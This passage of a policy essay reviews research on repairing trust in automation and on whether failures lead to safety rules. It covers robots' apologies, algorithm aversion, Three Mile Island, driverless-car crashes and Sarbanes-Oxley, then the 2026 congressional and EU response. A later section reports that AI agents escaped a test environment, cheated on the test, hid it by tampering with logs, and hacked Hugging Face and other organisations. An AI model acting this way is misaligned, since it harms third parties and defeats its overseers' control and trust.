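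The improvement was hard to notice, though, because the researchers never told participants which answers were right. Participants could only compare the aid's answers with their own. In a round of 50 images, someone who is right 70% of the time would disagree with a coin-flipping aid on about 25 images and with a perfect aid on about 15. She might blame the perfect aid for those 15 disagreements, even though she had made all the mistakes.

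The aid's initial reliability made a large difference to trust. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that began at 70% reliability and was perfect by the fourth round. Their trust rose over those four rounds, then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues therefore advise against letting people use automation until it is reasonably reliable. A hospital could run its prescription checker silently for a few months, compare its warnings with what the pharmacists did, and display the warnings only once enough of them were right.

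Use seems to recover more easily than trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the task with 80 people who answered both before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Stated trust stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse, but people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

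In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then told another 80 people the right answer after every image. People who began with an unreliable aid trusted it less throughout than people who began with a reliable one, although the feedback should have made recovery easy. Their accuracy still followed the aid's reliability, so they were apparently using advice they said they didn't trust much.

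How much people rely on current chatbots depends heavily on whether they get feedback about the answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser, usually a large language model. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how persuasive it still was. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, so participants couldn't tell the good adviser from the bad one. Reliance began high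 and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

Feedback worked in Jones's study but hardly at all in Holland and Neyedli's, perhaps because the studies tested different things. The quality of each of Jones's models stayed the same throughout the first four conversations, so feedback helped people form an opinion. The quality of Holland and Neyedli's aid kept changing, and feedback did little to make people revise an opinion they already had. If this explanation is right, feedback is better at preventing undeserved trust than at correcting undeserved distrust. Jones and colleagues could test this by making a bad model good halfway through.

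### Apologies, explanations and promises

Researchers use the term trust repair for anything a person, machine or company does to restore trust after a failure. Most of the experiments involve robots. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, which pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Each study compared robots that tried to repair trust after failing with robots that failed and made no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

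Single experiments can look much more encouraging. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on a building site. Trust fell sharply when the robot failed. The robot then made a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, and participants regained 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in the other. But every participant seems to have received the apology, so some of that recovery might have happened without it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust partly recovered even among people whose robot explained nothing. Their average score had risen to 6.21 by the end, while people who got an explanation reached 7.89, nearly back to their starting level.

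The trust people regained in Naderi's robot was mostly in how well it communicated. Their belief in its competence recovered only partly, which is reasonable because an apology without a fix is no evidence that the robot will do better next time.

An AI that accepts blame for a failure repairs trust slightly better than one that doesn't. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, about 500 people rated how far an AI doctor had repaired their trust after a failure. The average rating was 3.99 when the AI blamed itself and 3.77 when it blamed something else. A humanlike manner made a slightly larger difference (4.03 against 3.72), although it does not affect whether the next diagnosis will be correct.

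Attempts to repair trust become less effective when failures continue. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes another study by Esterwood and Robert, in which trust could not fully recover after three failures, whether each was followed by an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. Esterwood advises that a robot should master a task before trying to regain anyone's trust in its ability to do it.

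A repeated promise to fix an AI tool does little to restore trust, as a hypothetical example shows. An AI scribe makes a serious error in 20% of long notes, and its maker promises a fix. A doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the promise is good, in which case the rate will fall to 2%, so she expects errors in 11% of notes. The next long note contains an error, which is ten times as likely if the promise was empty, so her belief that it was good falls to about 9%. If the maker promises again and she gives the new promise the same 9% chance, she expects errors in about 18% of notes. The second promise lowers her estimate by less than two percentage points, compared with nine for the first.

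A vague apology contains no prediction that the next failure could prove false. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, found that trust fell more when a robot broke a promise than when it had offered a general apology. But a promise can work well until it is broken. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite an experiment in which a robot's promise to do better increased trust more than an explanation did. Developers should probably promise a fix if they are sure of it, but not if they only hope it will work.

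In Tabatabaei's experiment, 54 people assembled puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Their trust in the robot and their opinion of its intelligence fell less when it repeated the same failure than when it failed in three different ways. They also rated the robot higher if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong. People may find a predictable weakness easier to work around. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe logistics staff whose trust in an imperfect AI planning system grew because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. This is harder with general-purpose AI, because a developer can fix one kind of error and the same user can then run into another.

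### Errors and choices

People forgive a mistake more readily than a decision to risk their safety. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had people follow a virtual partner, either human or robot, through a simulated military mission. The partner was supposed to warn of danger, but the pair ran into a hazard. Some partners said they had failed to detect the threat, while others said they had put the mission first and knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk.

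Explaining an error repaired participants' belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining a choice repaired only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. Better sensors might make a partner that missed a threat safe, but they probably wouldn't stop a partner that accepted the risk on someone else's behalf from doing it again.

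Failures of commercial AI often involve both error and choice. If an AI scribe invents a drug in a medical note, that is an error, but if its maker had seen the problem in tests and sold the product anyway, that was a choice. A company can also make a choice after an error, by concealing it. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash. It could have blamed the collision on another driver and the dragging on its software, but it had no such excuse for the report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, partly because of their cost, so the concealment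 wasn't the only reason the business ended.

If people object to a choice, reversing it may work better than explaining it. Anthropic reversed its choice to secretly weaken Fable 5's answers, whereas the partner in Kox's experiment only gave its reasons. Another option is to compensate people for the damage. In an online experiment reported in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), a robot repeatedly broke people's trust and then tried to make amends. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again and reducing discomfort. Denial seems to be a poor strategy. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that it made people more uncomfortable than either an apology or compensation, whether the robot had been incompetent or dishonest.

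### Letting people adjust the system

Three years after their experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its answers. In most of the experiments, participants forecast high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One experiment used the airline-passenger task instead.

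| Task and participants | Permitted changes to the model's 20 forecasts | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of them | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% |
| Airline passengers, online | None | 47% |
| | Any change to 10 of them | 77% |
| | Up to 5 ranks each | 75% |
| Test scores, online | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles each | 71% |
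| | Up to 5 percentiles each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles each | 68% |

Almost as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles is far smaller than the model's usual error. On average, participants who could move a forecast by ten percentiles moved it by only about five, and those limited to two moved it by 1.3.

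These people knew the model was imperfect but hadn't watched it fail. A fourth experiment, with 818 people, came closer to testing trust repair. Participants made ten forecasts using either the model's unchanged answers or answers they could adjust, learned how far off those forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. Only the people who had been unable to adjust the model became significantly less satisfied. In the next round, 12% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. But most of the people who had been unable to adjust the model still chose to use it in some form, and their most common choice was a version they could adjust.

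Small adjustments need not reduce accuracy much. In the second round, people who could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who used the model alone (18.2). Those who could change the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. People had chosen their own methods, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people who chose each method. Still, in the airline experiment, people allowed to change ten forecasts by any amount did no better overall than people allowed no changes, even though far more of them used the model.

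A less accurate safety tool can therefore prevent more harm if enough extra people use it. Suppose a fixed prescription checker catches 90 of every 100 dangerous prescriptions, while pharmacists without it catch 50. If only 32% of equally busy hospitals accept it, all the hospitals together catch about 63 in 100. If 76% accept an adjustable version, it needs to catch only about 67 in 100 to match that result. Hospitals won't behave exactly like students betting on test scores, but the adjustable checker could be much less accurate than the fixed one and still prevent as much harm.

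Letting users make only limited changes is harder with a monitor that either blocks an AI agent's action or lets it through. A supplier could let customers change the settings for minor problems, such as an unusual file name, but not the block on deleting a database. Allowing customers to overrule every block would be closer to the unlimited changes in the airline experiment.

Another approach is to correct the belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Taly Reich, Alex Kaju and Sam Maglio found in seven studies that emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to trust and choose it. This may help explain why participants gave Rittenberg's aid no credit for improving, since nobody told them that it was. A developer that has fixed a fault should probably publish the error rates before and after the fix. It should also be careful with the word "learn", because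 correcting a chatbot today usually doesn't help the next user until the company releases a new version.

*Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 89 separate results, found that measures against algorithm aversion had an average benefit of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best, with a benefit of 0.55. By the conversion used earlier, a randomly chosen person who received an average intervention would view the algorithm more favourably than one who received none about 56% of the time, or 65% for a change of setting. Examples of such changes include presenting the task as more objective or telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. Neither improves the algorithm, so both could just as easily increase trust in a bad one.

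### Safety measures that win back trust

These experiments mostly study one person using one machine, so their results may not apply to a company facing a disillusioned public. A user sees a tool's successes as well as its failures, but people who follow AI through the news don't hear about the medical notes that an AI scribe got right. Even for regular users, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) points out that most studies set people fixed tasks, so researchers still know little about how trust develops in everyday use of language models.

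But a company can withdraw or redesign a product, which a robot in a laboratory can't do. In 1982 somebody put cyanide in bottles of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and killed seven people in the Chicago area. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles and relaunched the drug in tamper-resistant packaging. Tylenol's market share fell from about 35% to about 8%, then largely recovered within a year. The company had advantages that an AI developer may lack. An outsider had committed the crime, and every customer could see the new seal and understand how it would have prevented the deaths.

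Customers can't inspect an AI model in the same way, so they need someone else to do it. Jones's results are indirect evidence for independent testing, because people distinguished good advisers from bad ones only when an outside source told them who had been right. An independent tester could provide this information to a hospital that has no time to check a thousand old prescriptions itself. It is less certain that a good test result would bring customers back after a serious AI failure. The studies of changing reliability suggest that some would use the product again while still saying they distrusted it, and its supplier may be satisfied with that.

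Disclosing incidents has a drawback, since each report reminds customers of a failure. The robots that acknowledged their failures did better than those that carried on as if nothing had happened, and Cruise's experience suggests that a hidden failure can do more damage than a reported one. But participants in the robot experiments could see the failure anyway. A company whose failure nobody has noticed may decide it will lose less by staying silent, which is a reason to make reporting compulsory.

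Liability could help in two ways. Nagy's results suggest that compensation restores some trust, though a court-ordered payment may seem less generous than one a company offers. Liability also reduces how much trust a customer needs. A hospital that doubts the checker can still buy it if the supplier must pay for the injuries it causes.

If safety measures restore trust, companies have a commercial reason to adopt them after a failure, even without new laws. They also have a reason to adopt measures that only look reassuring. Suppose a supplier has lost 1,000 customers, each worth $1,000 a year. Independent testing and a redesign would cost $400,000 and bring back 600 of them, for a first-year gain of $200,000. An apology and a safety badge with no safety work behind it would cost $20,000 and bring back 500, for a gain of $480,000. Testing and redesign would be more profitable only if customers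 could recognise that the badge was meaningless. If that meant only 100 customers came back, the gain from the badge and apology would fall to $80,000.

Several findings suggest that cosmetic measures can help restore trust. A humanlike manner helped AI doctors regain trust, and a human decision-maker reassured people in Longoni's experiments, although Green doubts that such decision-makers can catch many errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch a classifier label 14 images. For most participants it flagged one harmless image as dangerous, and the rest saw no false alarm. Trust depended on when the false alarm came and how serious it was, as well as on accuracy. The researchers warn that a developer could order a system's outputs to "end on a high note". A supplier demonstrating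 a safety tool to a hospital board could do this by putting the hardest cases first.

If a supplier were caught doing this, Kox's experiment suggests that trust would be harder to repair than after an error, because the supplier chose to do it. But a hospital board that has seen only the supplier's own demonstration probably wouldn't catch it.

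## Whether failures and crashes lead to new safety rules

Companies that can win customers back with a meaningless safety badge may not pay for real testing until a law requires it. A serious failure gives legislators a reason to pass such a law, but voters and politicians soon turn to other problems.

### How long the opportunity lasts

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he calls focusing events. These are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a disaster alone often changes little. Earthquakes affected policy more than hurricanes did because scientists and engineers had organised to reduce earthquake damage and had proposals to offer. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates at the time.

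A disaster can also break a deadlock. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first only experts worry about a problem. Then an alarming event makes the public eager to solve it, until people learn what they would have to give up to do so. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and news coverage moves to a new problem. But Downs noted that agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic period usually remain after it ends.

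Neither Downs nor Birkland says how many months the opportunity lasts. Downs's account implies that it ends sooner for expensive measures. Congress might have time to make AI companies report accidents, which is cheap, but not to require testing of every new model before release. In Birkland's account, more depends on whether an organised group has a proposal ready, and a group that misses one chance can reintroduce its bill after the next disaster. Ellen and Ramzanali want plans in place before a crash for much the same reason.

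A shortfall, such as an AI scribe failing to save doctors time, rarely produces a focusing event because it doesn't happen on a particular day. A market crash is sudden and harmful, but it draws attention to lost money, and people would need another reason to connect it with AI safety.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, water pumps failed at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, too many for anyone to sort through. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the reactor held too much water. About half the core melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside,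 and most later studies found no effect on the health of people nearby.

Americans lost a good deal of faith in nuclear power. In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. In its report that October, the commission criticised the operators' training, the layout of the control room and the attitude of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff had come to assume that plants were safe enough. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year. It then required better training, clearer control rooms and plans to evacuate people living near a plant. The NRC already had broad powers over reactors, so it could make most of these rules without waiting for Congress.

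Companies that ran nuclear plants also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has inspected and rated its members' plants since 1979. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any plant could ruin the owners of every plant. The same spread of distrust that would hurt the supplier of a good prescription checker gave these companies a reason to police their competitors. Rees thought the arrangement worked partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could step in when a company ignored its peers.

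Americans used more nuclear power in the decade after the Three Mile Island accident, even though the public trusted it less and regulators controlled it more strictly. Utilities finished dozens of reactors that they were already building, and nuclear output more than doubled between 1980 and 1990. Utilities did cancel every reactor they had ordered after 1973, but orders had largely stopped well before the accident, as construction costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

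The stricter rules may have caused unintended harm. They made reactors more expensive, and where a utility burned coal instead, the air pollution probably killed more people than the reactor would have. A safety measure for one technology can make people less safe if they switch to a more dangerous one.

### Driverless cars after Uber and Cruise

Eight days after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state. Public fear of self-driving cars also rose. AAA, the American motoring club, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

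| AAA survey | Drivers who would be afraid | Recent accident |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber, March 2018 |
| January 2019 | 71% | |
| Early 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise, October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | 61% | |

Between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, AAA began letting drivers answer that they were unsure, so the first three figures aren't comparable with the rest. Fear rose by ten points after the Uber accident and had hardly fallen nine months later. It didn't rise after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the largest increase in the newer surveys came in the year before that.

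New federal rules came slowly and were modest. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted many driverless cars from existing safety standards and stopped states from setting their own. The Senate's version died at the end of 2018. The Uber accident probably hurt the bill's chances, although several senators had already objected to it. If the accident helped defeat the bill, it made the public safer in a way that a count of new rules would miss.

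In 2019, federal accident investigators recommended that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, require companies to submit safety assessments, which were voluntary. NHTSA didn't adopt the recommendation. In June 2021, more than three years after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. By then, crashes of Teslas with driver assistance had added to the pressure on NHTSA to act.

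NHTSA used this reporting order to fine Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 because the company's crash reports had left out the dragging. California had acted much sooner, suspending Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident. It could do so because companies already needed a permit to operate there. In 2024 the state passed a law that lets police issue a notice to a driverless car's maker when the car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine.

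Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025. The technology stayed in use after failures drove two companies out of the market, even though most drivers still told AAA they were afraid of it.

### The dot-com crash and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

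The dot-com crash is the closest of the three cases to a hype collapse. The Nasdaq, a stock index full of technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and was down 72% just after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Many internet companies had gone bankrupt by then. Congress passed no major law to protect investors in those 18 months.

Accounting fraud at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to tighten the rules on company accounts in 2002. Enron, an energy trading company, had hidden debts in partnerships that it controlled, and went bankrupt in December 2001. The House passed a fairly mild bill on company accounts in April 2002, and a Senate committee approved a stricter one in June. A week later, on June 25, the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had overstated its profits by $3.8 billion. The Senate then passed its bill 97 to 0, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act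 on July 30.

When WorldCom made its admission, the Nasdaq was about as low as it had been nine months earlier, in September 2001. The earlier fall had not led to a law, which suggests that Congress acted because of the fraud. The share of Americans with a lot of confidence in big business had also dropped, from 28% in 2001 to 20% in 2002, according to Gallup.

But the fall in prices probably made the law more likely in two indirect ways. Some of Enron's partnerships held Enron shares, so Enron could no longer use them to hide losses once the share price fell. And about half of American households owned shares, directly or through funds and pensions, so many voters had lost money by the time they learned about the fraud. With congressional elections due in November, few politicians wanted to be seen defending accountants.

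The Act requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts personally, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. Companies must also check their internal financial controls, and the Act created a board to regulate auditors. Some of the Act's ideas were years old. In 2000 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission had tried to stop audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, but the firms' lobbyists weakened his rule. In a 2005 article, the law professor Roberta Romano argued that Congress had hurriedly adopted proposals that the research didn't support. Small companies complained about the cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from one of the most expensive requirements, but the audit board survived, as Downs would have expected.

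None of this made the internet safer to use. The law dealt with lies to investors. Meanwhile, the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. A crash in AI shares that exposed a similar fraud would probably lead to rules on accounts and debts, much like those Ramzanali proposes. For a crash to lead to a safety law in the same way, legislators would probably need proof that a company had lied about safety, for example by hiding tests in which its model escaped from human control.

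### Failures that led to no law

These three cases are famous partly because of the rules that followed, so they are a poor guide to how often failures lead to rules. Suppose 10 of 100 serious failures lead to a new law, and people later remember 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Anyone who judges from the 18 they remember will think that half of all failures lead to laws, when only a tenth do.

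Writing on AI policy has the same problem of leaving out incidents that didn't change policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) says that high-profile incidents have driven policy shifts, but it lists only the shifts. Its examples include a British visa algorithm and two American state laws, one on AI in job interviews and one on bots that don't identify themselves.

The failure of England's exam algorithm in August 2020 changed little. England used the algorithm to set grades because the pandemic had stopped pupils from sitting their exams, and it lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had predicted. Pupils protested, and the government dropped the algorithm four days after publishing the results. Britain passed no general law on algorithmic decisions as a result. A government or company that quickly withdraws a faulty system can satisfy the people the system hurt and remove the pressure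 for a rule that would protect others.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the attack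 "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

This failure was harmful, sudden and rare, like Birkland's focusing events. But it made AI look dangerously capable, whereas a disappointing product makes AI look weak. The aftermath is therefore better evidence about the effects of harmful failures than about those of a hype collapse.

### What Americans wanted before and after

Americans wanted rules for AI before they knew about these incidents. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, says that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Respondents had to choose between two options, which can make opinions look firmer than they are.

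Polls taken after the incidents found similarly large majorities. In a national poll of adults that Quinnipiac University published on September 30, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slowed development. This figure matches the earlier one only by coincidence, since the questions were different. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

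The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

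Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on October 21, found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. Smaller majorities of frequent AI users (62%) and people who said they loved the technology (57%) also wanted more.

Demand for rules therefore depends only a little on enthusiasm. Suppose one in five Americans is enthusiastic about AI. If 57% of these enthusiasts and 66% of the whole country want more regulation, then about 68% of everyone else must want it too. Even if a crash led all the enthusiasts to adopt everyone else's views, national support would rise by only about two points. So disillusionment seems fairly unimportant to public support for rules in general. This doesn't settle Leicht's worry about rules against catastrophic risk,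 because Navigator asked about regulation without saying what kind.

The priority people give to AI changed much more than their opinion of it. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator's respondents put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. That share was 11% in August 2026 and 16% in September, and by October it had tripled to 21%. Over a similar period, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in March to 53% in September.

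The agents' escape was not the only reason 21% of respondents chose AI. Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction in the headlines in September, and candidates were arguing about data centres before the November elections. AI was still far behind inflation, which 61% chose. If Downs is right, the share choosing AI will fall once other news draws attention away, but the agencies and laws created before then could remain. Navigator could test whether the share falls by asking the same question through 2027.

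### Whether reading about an incident changes people's minds

Polls before and after an incident can't show that it changed anyone's opinion. Researchers would need to randomly choose who reads about the incident, then ask everyone about safety rules. Longoni's participants read about failed government algorithms, but the researchers asked them to predict further mistakes and didn't ask about laws. Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment of this kind on the 2026 incidents.

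Related experiments suggest that reading about AI can affect support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. Disappointment with AI might therefore increase support for regulation, but an experiment using messages about the environment is only weak evidence of how people react to accidents.

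Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about existential risk from AI distract people from present harms such as biased decisions. In their three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, the headlines made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. So an incident that raises support for rules on powerful models needn't reduce support for licensing AI scribes.

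*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning some advanced kinds, while those who trusted AI and AI companies were less likely to. People who trusted the government more were also more supportive of regulation. An AI scandal could therefore increase support for rules by reducing trust in AI companies, but some of that increase could disappear if people also lost trust in the government, as they did in the Philippines after the Dengvaxia vaccine scandal.

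The most direct evidence on the 2026 incidents comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, in late July, Engagious used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to argue that people should worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

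The participants had already supported the six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". As in the polls, the incident seems to have changed how seriously people took the danger more than which rules they wanted.

The focus groups can't prove this, because Engagious didn't assign people to the two scripts at random and changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious was also looking for the most persuasive case for regulation. Still, the results give safety advocates some reason to prefer an account of a real failure to a warning from a chief executive, especially if a market crash has left the executive with little credibility.

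Weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, most participants hadn't heard of it, which suggests that news familiar to experts may not reach voters. At the Senate hearing, Andy Kim worried that many incidents never become public. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would give legislators more occasions to act, which is a good reason to pass it first.

### Bills, promises and investigations

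Members of Congress reacted to the attack within days. A House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In early September, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when agents hack someone (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

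The main Senate effort was broader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the government the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so passing it could have removed some safety rules while adding others. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, only 16% of voters supported overriding state laws, making it the least popular proposal tested.

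On September 10, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce this bill the following week. Less than three weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were leading them, said no committee would act before the election. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on healthcare cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

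The attack may not have been the main reason for the negotiations. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people involved who said that Coxon's resignation largely motivated the Senate bill. A resignation isn't a disaster in Birkland's sense, since it harms nobody directly. It may have had more effect because it came after the attack, but we can't separate the effects of the two events.

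Senators were also already discussing the drawbacks of rules, which is when Downs expects enthusiasm to fade. At the hearing on September 30, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, both worried that slowing AI down would help China. Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let AI agents operate freely, since its government restricts the internet so heavily. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gives President Trump's continued opposition to regulation as another reason for the delay.

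Trump preferred a voluntary agreement, and on September 29 he signed one with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as Elon Musk and OpenAI's president. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, explain that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to test whether they work, and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Sarbanes-Oxley requires much the same of companies' accounts, and a chief executive who certifies false accounts can go to prison. Trump called the AI accord "morally binding", but Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* points out that nobody can enforce it in court.

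The nuclear industry's institute shows that companies can police themselves, but it had the NRC behind it. The AI accord has no such regulator, although its text allows for turning the promises into law later. The accord may instead make a law less likely by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem, as dropping the exam algorithm did in England. The accord does include outside auditors. In Navigator's survey, 48% of people named independent experts among those they most trusted to regulate AI, and 21% named AI companies.

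American courts could still apply existing law. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Johnson (2026) warns in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that current law may not give a clear answer. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the hearing, said criminal laws are hard to apply because they usually depend on what a person intended. He suggested holding companies strictly liable, without proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to vital infrastructure.

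The EU had already adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission gained powers to enforce it against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

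| Response to the agents' escape | Position by early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
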